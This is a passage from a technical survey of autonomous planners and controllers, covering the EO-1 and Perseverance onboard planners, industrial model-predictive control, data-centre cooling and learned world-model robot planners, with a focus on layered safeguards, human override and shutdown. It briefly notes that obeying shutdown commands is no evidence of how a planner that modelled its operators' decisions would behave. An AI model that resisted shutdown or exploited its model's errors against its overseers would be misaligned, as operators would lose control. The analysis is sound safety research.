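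The agent could still do harm until it was stopped, either by using too much memory, computing time or communication capacity, or by sending improper commands. The team tested the first danger by making the agent run a script that used up those resources. To guard against improper commands, specialists reviewed records of the agent's test runs, and a program checked its commands against the flight rules.

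During the second flight, a message about the ion engine never reached the agent. The agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but from then on its record of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and the agent completed the remaining objectives.

### Layers of checks on EO-1

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, the software on EO-1, could take goals from another program as well as from people. On 7 May 2004 the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. Image-analysis software on board detected new heat and requested another picture. The planner dropped an observation of the volcano Stromboli to make room, and EO-1 photographed Erebus again six and a half hours after the first picture. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues) estimates that the same response would have taken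 12 to 26 days with manual planning.

People on the ground learned of the detection about an hour after the planner had changed the schedule. But JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* explains that operators had to upload the goals for possible follow-up pictures in advance, and the planner could choose only among those.

The planner, CASPER, repaired schedules. When it found a conflict, such as two activities that needed the same instrument, it changed the schedule and checked again until no conflicts remained. An execution program called SCL then turned the schedule into commands. SCL rechecked the conditions for each command before sending it, then checked that the command had arrived and had the expected effect. The satellite's original flight software ran below SCL, and its fault protection could reject a dangerous command from any source, including the ground.

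In *Safe Agents in Space*, Tran, Chien and colleagues describe how the engineers divided protection against two hazards among these programs and the operators.

| Layer | An instrument stays on too long | The Sun shines into an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
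| SCL | Switches the instrument off if it has been on too long | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

A small program between SCL and the flight software could also block every command from the planner or shut the planner down. As a further precaution, the planner ran on the data recorder's processor rather than on the main computer.

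The layers were not fully independent. The engineers generated some of the redundant checks automatically, so a mistake in the source material could end up in more than one layer. They also had to leave out several of SCL's checks on time-critical commands, because data about the satellite's state did not arrive regularly enough. For those commands, SCL gave little more protection than an ordinary list of commands.

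To build the domain model, the team studied the satellite's operating documents and then had the planner recreate pictures that operators had already taken. If the planner ordered two commands differently than the operators had, the team might have missed a constraint. Specialists in each part of the satellite then reviewed the model and listed possible hazards. The team had time for roughly 2,400 test runs, too few to test every combination of the 38 settings. Even with only two values for each setting, there would have been $2^{38}$ combinations, or about 270 billion.

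By July 2005 about 25 anomalies had occurred, and the mission lost pictures in four of them. The most common cause was an error in the model. The mission had no accurate copy of the satellite on the ground, and its simulators were built on several wrong assumptions about how the satellite behaved. Anomalies were generally more frequent after new software releases. Operators sent new goals throughout this period, and EO-1 took more than 3,000 pictures under the planner's control. This fits the Deep Space 1 project's view that new code is riskier than new goals, although engineers may also have noticed more anomalies after each release because they were watching more closely.

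Tran and colleagues describe four of the anomalies in detail, two of which were false alarms. On 1 April 2004, a bug in the flight software's timekeeping made SCL treat a step in processing a picture of Alaska as failed when it had succeeded. Two image analyses depended on that step. The planner had already committed to the first and couldn't withdraw it, so SCL blocked it. The second was an hour away, and the planner removed it from the schedule. On 26 February 2005, the processor was so busy that SCL did not detect that an instrument cover had closed, and SCL sent the command to close it again. Both responses were safe, though the mission lost some image analysis in the first.

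In the other two cases, the model contained a constraint that was wrong or too strict. On 15 July 2004 EO-1 was due to send its stored pictures to the ground and then erase them. SCL's model required the transceiver to show the correct voltage and current before it was switched on, but those readings are valid only when it is on. SCL therefore blocked the transmission. It also blocked the erasure, because another constraint required a successful transmission first. Operators then sent the pictures down manually. Ground tests had missed the error because the test equipment had no transceiver and always showed the readings of one that was on.

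The anomaly of 31 January 2005 began when operators made an unscheduled contact with EO-1 and manually switched on its transceiver. The next scheduled contact included a command to switch the transceiver on. This created a conflict because the planner's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off, and it was already on. The planner deleted the scheduled contact to remove the conflict. The operators switched the transceiver off when they had finished, which removed the cause of the conflict, but the planner did not restore the scheduled contact because its start time was too close.

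The planner treated the contact as an activity it could delete when the schedule and the satellite's state disagreed, although it had no goal that favoured losing contact. EO-1 had about five contacts a day, so losing one mattered little, but some deep-space missions are in contact only once a week or less. Chien and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, in which the planner registers manual commands as unexplained changes in the spacecraft and may rearrange the schedule in response. They recommend suppressing these responses, because otherwise operators who step in to help can disrupt the plan they are trying to protect.

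The team repaired both models by removing the constraint. In the earlier disk example, an effect missing from the model allowed a harmful plan. Here the models were too restrictive, so the software did too little. Removing a restriction fixes that, but it also removes any protection the restriction gave. The team judged that dropping the rule about the transceiver's changes of state posed no risk to the satellite, but admitted the solution was not ideal. Waiting to resolve a conflict until shortly before it was due to occur might have saved the contact without weakening the model, but the software for doing so was still experimental.

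### The onboard planner on Perseverance

Until October 2023, Perseverance's operators used a method from earlier Mars rovers, in which a master sequence of commands fixed when each activity began and when the rover slept. They had to allow generous margins, which wasted time and energy whenever an activity finished early. Now they send the rover up to 100 activities, each with a priority, a time window and conditions it must meet. The onboard planner decides when to carry out each activity, warm the motors and let the rover sleep.

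This is a narrower kind of goal than the Remote Agent received, because people still choose the individual activities. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the project reassured its scientists that they would still control what each activity contained and when it was allowed to happen.

Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* describes the scheduler on Perseverance, which takes activities in order of priority, puts each one where it satisfies the constraints, and never goes back to move it. Suppose one picture can be taken at any time between 9:00 and 12:00, a less important one only between 9:00 and 10:00, and each takes an hour. If the scheduler puts the first at 9:00, the second no longer fits. A planner that could backtrack would move the first to 10:00 and fit in both. An activity can therefore be missing from Perseverance's schedule even though it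 was possible.

In return, the scheduler is fast and predictable. Its designers could show that it always finishes, and they estimated that a run would take less than 30 seconds and certainly no more than a minute. The Remote Agent's planner, which could backtrack, sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan. Perseverance's scheduler can also improve its schedule many times, because it runs about 16 times per sol, or Martian day, for example when an activity fails or ends at an unexpected time. Between runs, a simpler program moves activities slightly earlier or later.

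Operators can specify how a failure should affect the rest of the plan. An activity may require an earlier one to succeed, or only require that the earlier one has finished or isn't in the schedule. In one test, engineers made an activity fail on purpose. The planner dropped an activity that required it to succeed, then carried out two later ones that could run without the dropped activity. One failure therefore doesn't have to cancel everything after it, but operators can still require, for example, that the preparations for a drive succeed.

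The project waited to introduce the planner until the rover had worked on Mars for about 500 sols under the old method, so engineers could test the planner on hundreds of real plans. Between May and July 2023 they let it control the rover in three trials. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, heating and communication, still with dummy activities, and the third covered a full sol of real work. More than 150 staff completed a training course before regular use began on 5 October 2023. The first version could change the timing of activities but not the order operators had set. A later version could also reorder activities or add optional ones.

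Some features have never been switched on, including choosing activities to make the best use of data storage, lengthening activities when time allows, and aiming for a preferred time within a window. Waldram explains that their value to the mission did not justify the work of testing them and preparing operators for them. The designers also rejected a method that would have adjusted how far ahead the planner commits to its schedule, because the gains were too small for the added complexity. These decisions limited the number of possible behaviours the project had to test.

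By February 2025, engineers had completed 182 test cases for the Mars 2020 rover's onboard planner. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, count 59 problem reports on the planner from testing and six from flight. Heating caused much of the trouble. The right amount of heating depends on the time of day and on which activities share a heated part, and heating can continue while the main computer is asleep.

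By 29 January 2025 the planner had run 257 plans covering 429 sols. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission. This count includes ground software and procedures, so it is higher than Reich and Chien's six. Six of the 25 concerned failed activities, and in another case a software flaw made the rover reject a plan file. None of the anomalies forced the project to stop using the planner. The project returned to the old method only for a software update and for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication.

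By 25 September 2025, the totals had reached 384 plans and 656 sols, and still no anomaly had caused a return to the old method (Chien 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). By December 2025, they had passed 400 plans and 700 sols, according to Chien (2026), *Trusted AI on Mars*, an abstract for a conference talk in October 2026. The onboard planner is separate from the generative AI that the mission team used to plan two drives in 2025, which JPL describes in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

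The project never stood the planner down, which is good evidence that the planner was useful and that its faults were manageable. But stopping it would have been a human decision, and the project had other reasons to work around a moderate problem and keep the planner running. Waldram notes that keeping the old method in regular use would have meant supporting two sets of tools and training staff in both, with a greater risk of mistakes.

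### Separating the goal input from the safeguards

Taking goals as an input helped these missions mainly by letting people change plans quickly. When EO-1 lost two ground stations that normally handled more than half of its contacts, operators could build new schedules within hours. The satellite's yearly operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL attributes about half of the saving to the software.

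People could also use the goal input to work around known bugs. The Deep Space 1 review board chose goals that avoided them, and Perseverance's engineers dealt with some of the 57 anomalies from their first test campaign by giving operators a new rule instead of changing the code. This is quick and leaves tested software unchanged. But the bug remains, and the protection lasts only as long as people remember the rule or a tool enforces it.

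Keeping the domain model separate from the planner helped with repairs. EO-1's engineers could trace a lost contact to one constraint and delete that constraint without touching the planning software. Their experiment was meant for another mission, Techsat-21, and they reused more than 80% of the flight software when they moved it to EO-1, although they had to write the models again. Even so, a small change to a model could require a lot of testing. The Remote Agent's engineers sometimes avoided changing the model by ruling out the situation that would have required the change.

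Much of the protection against damage came from expert review and external safeguards, which did not depend on the goal input. EO-1's flight software already protected the satellite before the planner was installed. The planners' models kept many dangerous activities out of the schedules, but operators who write commands by hand also follow flight rules, so it is unclear whether this improved safety.

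No mission flew with a layer removed, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The four EO-1 anomalies give a rough idea. In July 2004, SCL prevented a loss of data by rejecting a command to erase the pictures, but an error in its own model had created the danger by blocking the transmission. A count of how often the lower layers stopped a dangerous command from the planner would be more informative, especially if it included false alarms.

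None of these missions had a comparison group. Perseverance comes closest, because it spent more than two years on Mars under the old method, but the terrain, the season and the team's experience had changed by the time the planner took over. In simulation, engineers gave the planner activities from old driving plans to estimate how much further the rover could have driven and how much energy it could have saved, but this comparison did not measure safety. The figure of 25 anomaly reports out of 159 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many the old method would have produced over the same period.

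A run of successes is also weak evidence about rare failures. If each plan independently had about a 0.8% chance of forcing a stand-down, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 384 plans. Real plans vary in risk and are not independent, so even this limit on the failure rate is optimistic. The Remote Agent's deadlock appeared in flight after thousands of ground runs without it. People who built or ran the planners also wrote these accounts, and JPL's report on EO-1 includes a plan for promoting the software to other missions.

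Finally, the goals came from a narrow range. Trained staff prepared them, and engineers had tested the planners on similar ones. The accounts describe no trial in which someone deliberately sent a harmful goal to see which layer would stop it. None of these planners predicted how its actions would affect its operators' decisions to stop it, so the fact that they obeyed shutdown commands is no evidence of how a planner that made such predictions would behave.

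## The operating record of model-predictive control in industry

Planners have controlled only a few spacecraft, but Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,600 vendor installations of MPC as of the end of 1999. Of the installations they could classify, 67% were in oil refining.

In an example adapted from *MPC* (Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, 2009), a company wants to put as much feed as possible through two distillation columns. The second column is prone to flooding, which happens when vapour rises so fast that liquid can no longer drain down. A growing pressure difference across the column is an early sign of flooding.

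The operator usually passes targets from the planning layers above MPC to the controller, and may also have to deal with a late shipment or a full product tank. Every 30 seconds to two minutes, the controller calculates the most profitable steady state that its model and limits allow, then a series of moves towards it. In this example, it raises the feed until the pressure difference approaches its limit.

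An MPC controller usually adjusts valves indirectly, by changing the setpoints of proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. These are simple devices that run about once a second, and each adjusts one valve to hold one measurement, such as a flow, at its setpoint.

Most of the profit comes from working closer to the limits, according to Qin and Badgwell, who cite Richalet and colleagues. Suppose a temperature must not exceed 100 degrees and normally swings 5 degrees above and below its setpoint, so the operator has to choose a setpoint of 95 or less. If MPC cuts the swings to 2 degrees, the setpoint can rise to 98. The temperature still peaks at 100, so the company has taken the whole benefit of better control as profit and gained no extra safety margin.

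### What people can change while the plant runs

| Change | Who usually makes it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A target or limit | Operator | The controller uses it in its next run, within about two minutes |
| Which variables MPC handles | Operator | The same |
| Switching MPC off | Operator | Immediate |
| Weights and prices | Engineer | Quick to enter, but often needs trial and error |
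| The model | Engineer | Days of tests on the plant, then checks |

MPC is easy to stop because the plant can run without it. When it stops, the PID controllers typically hold their last setpoints or switch to a fallback that engineers have prepared.

The weights are harder to adjust than the targets. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) shows how a small controller with one input and one output responds to a new setpoint. To get clearly different responses, a single weight had to be changed in tenfold steps, from 0.1 to 1,000. An operator who wants the controller to act a little more gently can't easily tell what value to set, and a large controller has many such weights.

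Replacing the model takes the longest, because engineers have to test the plant and fit a new model to the results. Darby and colleagues estimate that this work often takes more than half of the time spent on an MPC project. During the test, engineers have to move each input far enough to distinguish its effect from noise while keeping the plant's products saleable. At one Saudi Aramco refinery, software that moved seven inputs at once finished the test in about four days, much faster than the original test.

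Most packages can load a new model into a running controller automatically. But Forbes and colleagues say that engineers still have to examine important changes to the model and find out what in the plant caused them, or they can't support the controller afterward. A wrong prediction may therefore persist for weeks, whereas an operator can correct a wrong target within minutes.

### How commercial controllers compare with the theory

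Each vendor decided what to call an application in the count of 4,600, so a controller with 603 outputs and 283 inputs counted once, and so did an engine controller that a manufacturer might sell in thousands of cars. The count left out controllers that companies such as ExxonMobil installed for themselves, and it doesn't show how many installations were still running.

The products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed all enforced strict limits on inputs, including limits on how fast an input could change. Nearly all used soft limits on outputs, which can be exceeded at a penalty. In the flooding example, the limit on the pressure difference would therefore normally be soft, and only the limits on the PID setpoints would be strict.

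Qin and Badgwell found that no product made full use of the theory that guarantees stability. Engineers relied on simulation to check their settings, although they could not simulate every combination of limits that might become active. They did not regard instability as a serious problem in practice and were more concerned with when to stop testing the plant and how to find out why a controller was performing badly.

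By 2009, according to Darby and colleagues, most controllers made each plan consistent with the steady state chosen in the first calculation, which has much the same effect as the end condition in proofs about MPC. At the time of the earlier survey, DMC-plus, a leading product, already approximated this by heavily weighting the end of the plan. If the plan still ended far from the steady state, it turned itself off.

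Industry was slower to adopt guarantees that allow for errors in the model. In Qin and Badgwell's survey, only one vendor, Honeywell, let engineers use estimates of those errors when designing a controller. Twelve years later, Forbes and colleagues reported that almost every package produced such estimates but that the control algorithms made no explicit use of them. An engineer unsure about part of the model could only make the controller less aggressive or leave that part out. The industrial record is therefore evidence about MPC with soft limits, frequent replanning and engineers nearby, and offers little evidence about how well the robust designs would work.

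### Why operators tighten the limits or switch MPC off

MPC can worry an operator even when it is working correctly. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine that uses two steam pressures to keep two moisture levels on target. With separate controllers, each pressure controlled one moisture level. After a disturbance, the first moisture level returned to its target, but the second stayed off target because its steam pressure had reached its limit. MPC let the first moisture level fall below its target because this brought the second closer to its own. To an operator used to separate controllers, the first steam pressure would seem to be overreacting for no reason.

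Forbes and colleagues warn that operators who don't understand a model-predictive controller's moves may switch it off, possibly for the rest of the shift. Other operators may leave everything to the controller and blame it for every problem.

Operators can also leave the controller on but "pinch" it by setting an input's upper and lower limits close together. If MPC can set the feed rate anywhere between 80 and 120 tonnes an hour, for example, an operator who is happy with 100 might change the limits to 99 and 101. The controller can then barely adjust the feed rate. Darby and colleagues say that operators typically do this when a controller performs badly or when they don't understand it.

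Pinching an input's limits is a quick and effective correction that an operator can make without an engineer, because MPC treats limits on inputs as strict. But a controller with most of its inputs pinched has little room to respond to a disturbance. It may have an excellent service factor (the share of time it is switched on) while achieving almost nothing. Companies therefore also track saturation, which shows how many variables are at their limits.

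Many controllers switch off automatically if they can't find a steady state in which the flows into and out of a tank balance, since the tank's level otherwise keeps rising or falling. Darby and colleagues note that this makes such controllers sensitive to a spike in a measurement. If one controller runs the whole plant, a single set-up error can stop all of it, whereas operators can switch off one of several small controllers and keep the others running. When Qin and Badgwell surveyed vendors, AspenTech preferred one large controller, and others preferred to divide the plant among smaller ones.

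A controller that worked well at first can also get worse. The feedstock changes, valves begin to stick, and engineers rebuild part of the plant, so the model no longer matches it. Even a small error can matter if two inputs have nearly the same effect. Suppose opening either of two valves by one unit raises both of two temperatures by one degree, but the model wrongly gives the second valve an effect of 1.05 degrees on the second temperature:

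$$\text{plant: } T_1 = u_1 + u_2,\;\; T_2 = u_1 + u_2 \qquad\quad \text{model: } T_1 = u_1 + u_2,\;\; T_2 = u_1 + 1.05\,u_2.$$

If the controller has to raise $T_2$ by one degree and hold $T_1$ still, the model's solution is to open the second valve by 20 units and close the first by 20. In the plant, neither temperature changes. $T_2$ is still one degree too low, so the controller repeats the move until a valve reaches its limit. Darby and colleagues call this exploiting a fictitious degree of freedom. They warn that the danger grows with the size of the controller, because a larger model contains more combinations of inputs that could cause this problem.

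Qin and Badgwell found no established way to tell whether a model had seriously deteriorated after the controller went into service. According to Forbes and colleagues, companies still had no standard way to monitor MPC in 2015. In a Japanese survey by Kano and Ogawa (2010), a third of users called responding to deterioration a major problem. After a few years, the plant can also have changed too much to compare with its performance before MPC, which makes it hard to tell how much the controller still contributes.

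Darby and colleagues report that neglected problems lead to low service factors or to companies switching MPC off for good. Neither they nor Forbes and colleagues say how often this happens across the industry. At Saudi Aramco, which had more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities, Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better use of MPC where operators had basic training in it and talked regularly with the engineers. This observation comes from people who worked there, and it fits the reasons operators have for switching MPC off. However, well-run sites may simply be better at training and communication as well as at using MPC.

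### Where a plant's safety comes from

Process plants rely on safety instrumented systems, rather than MPC, to prevent explosions. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires companies to keep them independent enough that a fault in ordinary control cannot disable them, unless the control system itself meets the safety standard. A safety instrumented system usually has its own sensors, logic unit and valves. It carries out a simple action, such as cutting off the fuel when a pressure passes a fixed value, regardless of the MPC controller's target.

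A short calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose that about once in ten years ordinary control fails in a way that could burst a tank. A shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100, and so does a relief valve. If these failures are independent, the expected rate of burst tanks is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \text{ per year.}$$

Now suppose the shutdown system uses the same pressure sensor as the controller. If the sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller may let the pressure rise, and the shutdown system won't detect it. This kind of failure therefore bursts the tank about 100 times as often.

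Under the standard, a company also may not assume that an ordinary control system reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten unless that system itself meets the standard. One practical reason for separating control and safety systems is that operators change MPC limits during normal work and engineers replace the MPC models, while any change to a safety function needs formal review and testing.

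A good safety record at a plant with MPC is thus weak evidence that MPC made the plant safe. Smoother control could prevent some emergencies, but working closer to the limits could cause others. The indicators that Forbes and colleagues list, such as service factor, saturation and model quality, show whether MPC is in use and performing well, but not how often a shutdown system had to act. Comparing how often it acts with MPC on and off, under similar conditions, would be a much better way to judge MPC's effect on safety.

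### Data-centre cooling with a learned model

Refinery engineers fit their models to data from planned tests and then check the models. Google has gone further in its data centres by letting software learn to predict how its own actions affect cooling. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) tested a controller that started with almost no information about the server floor it had to cool.

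For three hours, the program varied the fans and water valves at random, within a range that earlier data suggested was safe and with a limit on the size of each change. It fitted a linear model to the results and then used ordinary MPC, replanning every 30 seconds. Lazic and colleagues gave the controller explicit targets for air temperature and pressure. When they changed the temperature target during one run, temperatures moved to the new value quickly and with little overshoot, so they could change the goal without retraining the model. But only the fan and valve commands had strict limits. The controller penalized deviations from the temperature target, but the optimization did not guarantee a safe temperature.

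Lazic and colleagues also trained a model on a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data. Cooling with this model cost about 7% more under comparable conditions. The old controllers had kept a fixed difference between the temperatures of the cooled air and the incoming water, so the model could learn that pattern without learning what the fans and valves did. Each model ran for only about a day. Lazic and colleagues estimated that their method could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs compared with the old controllers, which were still cheaper when the servers were less busy and the water was cooler.

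Another Google system controls the plant that supplies the cold water. It began in 2016 by recommending actions to operators, who found them too much work to carry out and asked for automatic control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic system, which reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain and actions that would break limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits, much as the layers on EO-1 checked the planner's commands.

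Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older rules take over smoothly. The system also switches to a neutral state automatically if it breaks a safety limit. Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, which gave up some of the possible savings. Over nine months, the improvement over past performance rose from 12% to about 30%. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often the checks rejected an action or how often operators took over.

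Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a fuller account of a similar program, which they tested on a university's cooling plant and a mixed-use commercial building. The program generates up to 100,000 possible actions that satisfy 59 limits on commands. For each action $a$ in the current state $s$, a group of networks predicts energy use and 24 other quantities, such as the highest value that a temperature will reach. The program keeps an action only if, for every such quantity $c$ with an upper limit $u$,

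$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average prediction, $\sigma_c$ measures how much the networks disagree, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the program is. The program usually chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use after a similar allowance for disagreement, but it sometimes tries another to collect data.

Because $u$ is outside the networks, staff can change a limit without retraining, though a limit on a quantity that the networks don't predict would need a new output and more training. Luo and colleagues chose this search over a policy network partly because a single network would have been hard to train to satisfy so many limits. They could guarantee that commands would stay within their limits, but the limits on future sensor readings held only if the predictions were right.

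Ordinary accuracy tests at first missed a flaw in the networks' predictions. The old controller had followed fixed rules and varied many settings very little, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the load without using the program's actions at all. Luo and colleagues discovered this by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They gave the networks fewer inputs and later trained them only on data from the program's own exploration, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

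The limits also caused problems. Facility managers could recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write all their requirements as formulas in advance. In some control cycles the limits contradicted one another and left no allowed action. In others they ruled out actions that the old controller took routinely. Luo and colleagues worked with the managers and the equipment company, Trane, to find the conflicts and relax some of the limits. The building's own control system kept its safety checks throughout and could change an unsafe command or return to the old rules.

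In three-month tests at each site, the program and the old controller alternated, usually daily. The program used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the commercial building. It met most of the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old controller did. Alternating the two gives better evidence than a comparison with past performance, but Luo and colleagues had no time to test which of their many corrections had mattered.

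*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these tests as field experiments, not as a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's own data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller might be a form of predictive control. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a production data centre with a controller trained on recorded data. The Uptime Institute cautions in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could save.

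Trust is still an obstacle. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicts that operators of very large supercomputers will be reluctant to rely on an optimizer they can't inspect. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated cooling tasks, includes a plan to introduce learned controllers in stages. After simulation and hardware tests, the controller would run in "shadow mode". It would receive live data and choose actions, which the software would record but not carry out, so operators could compare them with the existing system's actions. This could expose obviously bad actions before they do damage. But operators wouldn't see how the cooling system responds to the new actions, and a model that had learned to ignore its own actions might still look accurate.

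## Experiments in which the planner's world model is learned

The data-centre controllers predicted a few dozen sensor readings. Robotics researchers have trained networks to predict what a robot's camera will show after each possible movement. Such a network is a world model. The goal is still a separate input and a search still chooses the actions, so a user can change the task by giving the robot a different picture of the goal.

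### Planning towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that works this way. The system, V-JEPA 2-AC, contains two networks. An encoder, trained first on video, turns each camera image into a grid of numbers that summarizes the scene. A predictor, trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, takes that summary, the arm's position and a possible movement, and predicts the summary of the next image. Researchers call designs that predict summaries instead of pixels joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

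To set a task, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then repeats this loop:

1. Encode the current image and the goal photograph.
2. Draw 800 possible movements at random.
3. Predict the summary that would follow each movement.
4. Score each prediction by its distance from the summary of the goal photograph.
5. Draw new movements similar to the best ones and score those, for ten rounds in all.
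6. Carry out the movement that results, take a new picture and start again.

In symbols, the search looks for the movements $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that minimize

$$\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $P$ is the predictor, $s$ the arm's position, $z$ the summary of the current image and $z_g$ the summary of the goal. This is MPC with a photograph in place of the target $r$.

The MPC problem in the first section also had a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed states, but V-JEPA 2-AC has no such set. It limits only the size of each movement, to about 13 cm, because larger movements are unusual in its training data. A rule such as "stay a metre away from people" would be hard to add because no single number in the summary represents the distance to a person.

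### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick plans whose outcomes it overestimates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose the delivery robot compares ten routes that all take 60 seconds, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The luckiest of ten such errors is about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so the best route appears to take 52 seconds. With 1,000 routes the luckiest error is about 3.2 standard deviations, and the best route appears to take 44 seconds. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, give an upper limit on this bias for $N$ candidates and errors of size $\sigma$:

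$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The robot loses no time in this example because all the routes are equally good, but it can lose time if the model predicts some routes less accurately than others. Suppose 990 familiar routes take 60 seconds each, with a typical prediction error of 1 second, and ten unfamiliar routes take 70 seconds each, with a typical error of 15 seconds. The model's lowest prediction will be about 57 seconds for the familiar routes and about 47 for the unfamiliar ones. The planner then chooses an unfamiliar route 88% of the time, although each one takes 10 seconds longer than a familiar route.

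Real errors are not independent, since similar plans share the same mistakes. How much a planner exploits them also depends on how it searches. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared the sampling method described above with gradient-based planning, which works out how a small change to each action would alter the predicted result and then adjusts all the actions at once. For each plan they measured

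$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}},$$

the actual distance from the goal after carrying out the plan in a simulator, minus the distance that the world model predicted. In a simulated maze, the gap grew as gradient-based planning went on. The predicted distance kept falling, but the actual distance did not. Sampling produced almost no gap. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradients lead more easily to situations outside the training data, and that nothing in ordinary training makes a world model respond smoothly to small changes in the actions.

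### Three remedies

In 2018, Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced PETS, a system that used an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learn from different samples of the data. As in Luo and colleagues' cooling program, disagreement among the networks serves as a rough measure of uncertainty. PETS simulated each plan with several networks and scored the average result. On a simulated running robot, it needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a model. The experiments measured how fast PETS learned each task, but did not test whether people could switch it to another task or make it obey constraints.

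A planner can also penalize uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 routes, adding one standard deviation to each predicted time cuts the share of unfamiliar choices from 88% to 30%, and adding two cuts it to 3%. This works only if the planner's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If no recording in the training data shows a fire door locking behind a robot, every network in an ensemble may confidently predict that the door will open again. A penalty also discourages good plans that are unfamiliar.

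The remaining remedy is to train on the planner's own choices, so that the training data include the mistakes it tends to make. He and colleagues did this with a planner that has several levels, where an upper level proposes intermediate goals and a lower level tries to reach them. An upper level that relies on an ordinary world model often proposes goals that the lower level can't reach. They instead trained the upper level to predict where the lower level would end up, using only attempts that the robot had carried out. In one demonstration, where a cup was blocking a drawer, their robot moved the cup first, whereas an earlier planner of this kind pulled at the drawer.

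A proof for an idealized world shows that training on imagined outcomes can leave an over-optimistic upper level just as optimistic as before, while training on real outcomes corrects it. The system succeeded in 50.7% of trials on LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks. It takes its goals as text, but it was allowed about 10,000 practice episodes for each set of tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle goals of a different kind.

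Agrawal and colleagues had less success with the same idea. They ran gradient-based plans in a simulator, added the true outcomes to the training data and retrained the world model. Success stayed at 76% on a block-pushing task and 80% on a task of getting past a wall, and rose only in the maze, from 68% to 88%. Adversarial training, which trains the world model on recorded examples after small changes chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible, helped on all three tasks. It raised success to 92%, 96% and 98%. It also made the model's response to small changes smoother, which the extra data had not done.

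Training on the planner's choices has the further drawback, outside a simulator, that someone has to let the robot carry out its over-optimistic plans before it can learn from them.

### How well new goals work

The three systems below accept a new goal without retraining, and their developers tested each of them on a real robot arm.

| System | Goal | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, 2025 | Photographs | 10 per task in each of two labs | Moving a cup to a new place 80%, a box 65% |
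| RoboJEPA, October 2026 | One photograph | 30 per task | Grasping 67%, lifting 50%, moving an object to a new place 27% |
| S-JEPA, November 2026 | One photograph, or typed instructions | 100 | 85% from a photograph, 94% from instructions |

None of the recordings used to train V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor came from either lab, so both the room and the goal were unfamiliar. Octo, a trained policy that Assran and colleagues fine-tuned on the same collection of robot recordings, moved the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. But for these tasks, people gave V-JEPA 2-AC two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

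RoboJEPA was given only the final photograph, so its 27% does not represent a decline from 80%. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained world models of different sizes on about 2.9 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. As the models grew from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, their success rate at lifting rose from 2% to 50%. $\pi_{0.5}$, a trained policy that takes typed instructions, moved objects more reliably, at 53%, but never succeeded at lifting. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. A planner that compares pictures doesn't depend on how often a word appears in training data, but the two systems differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

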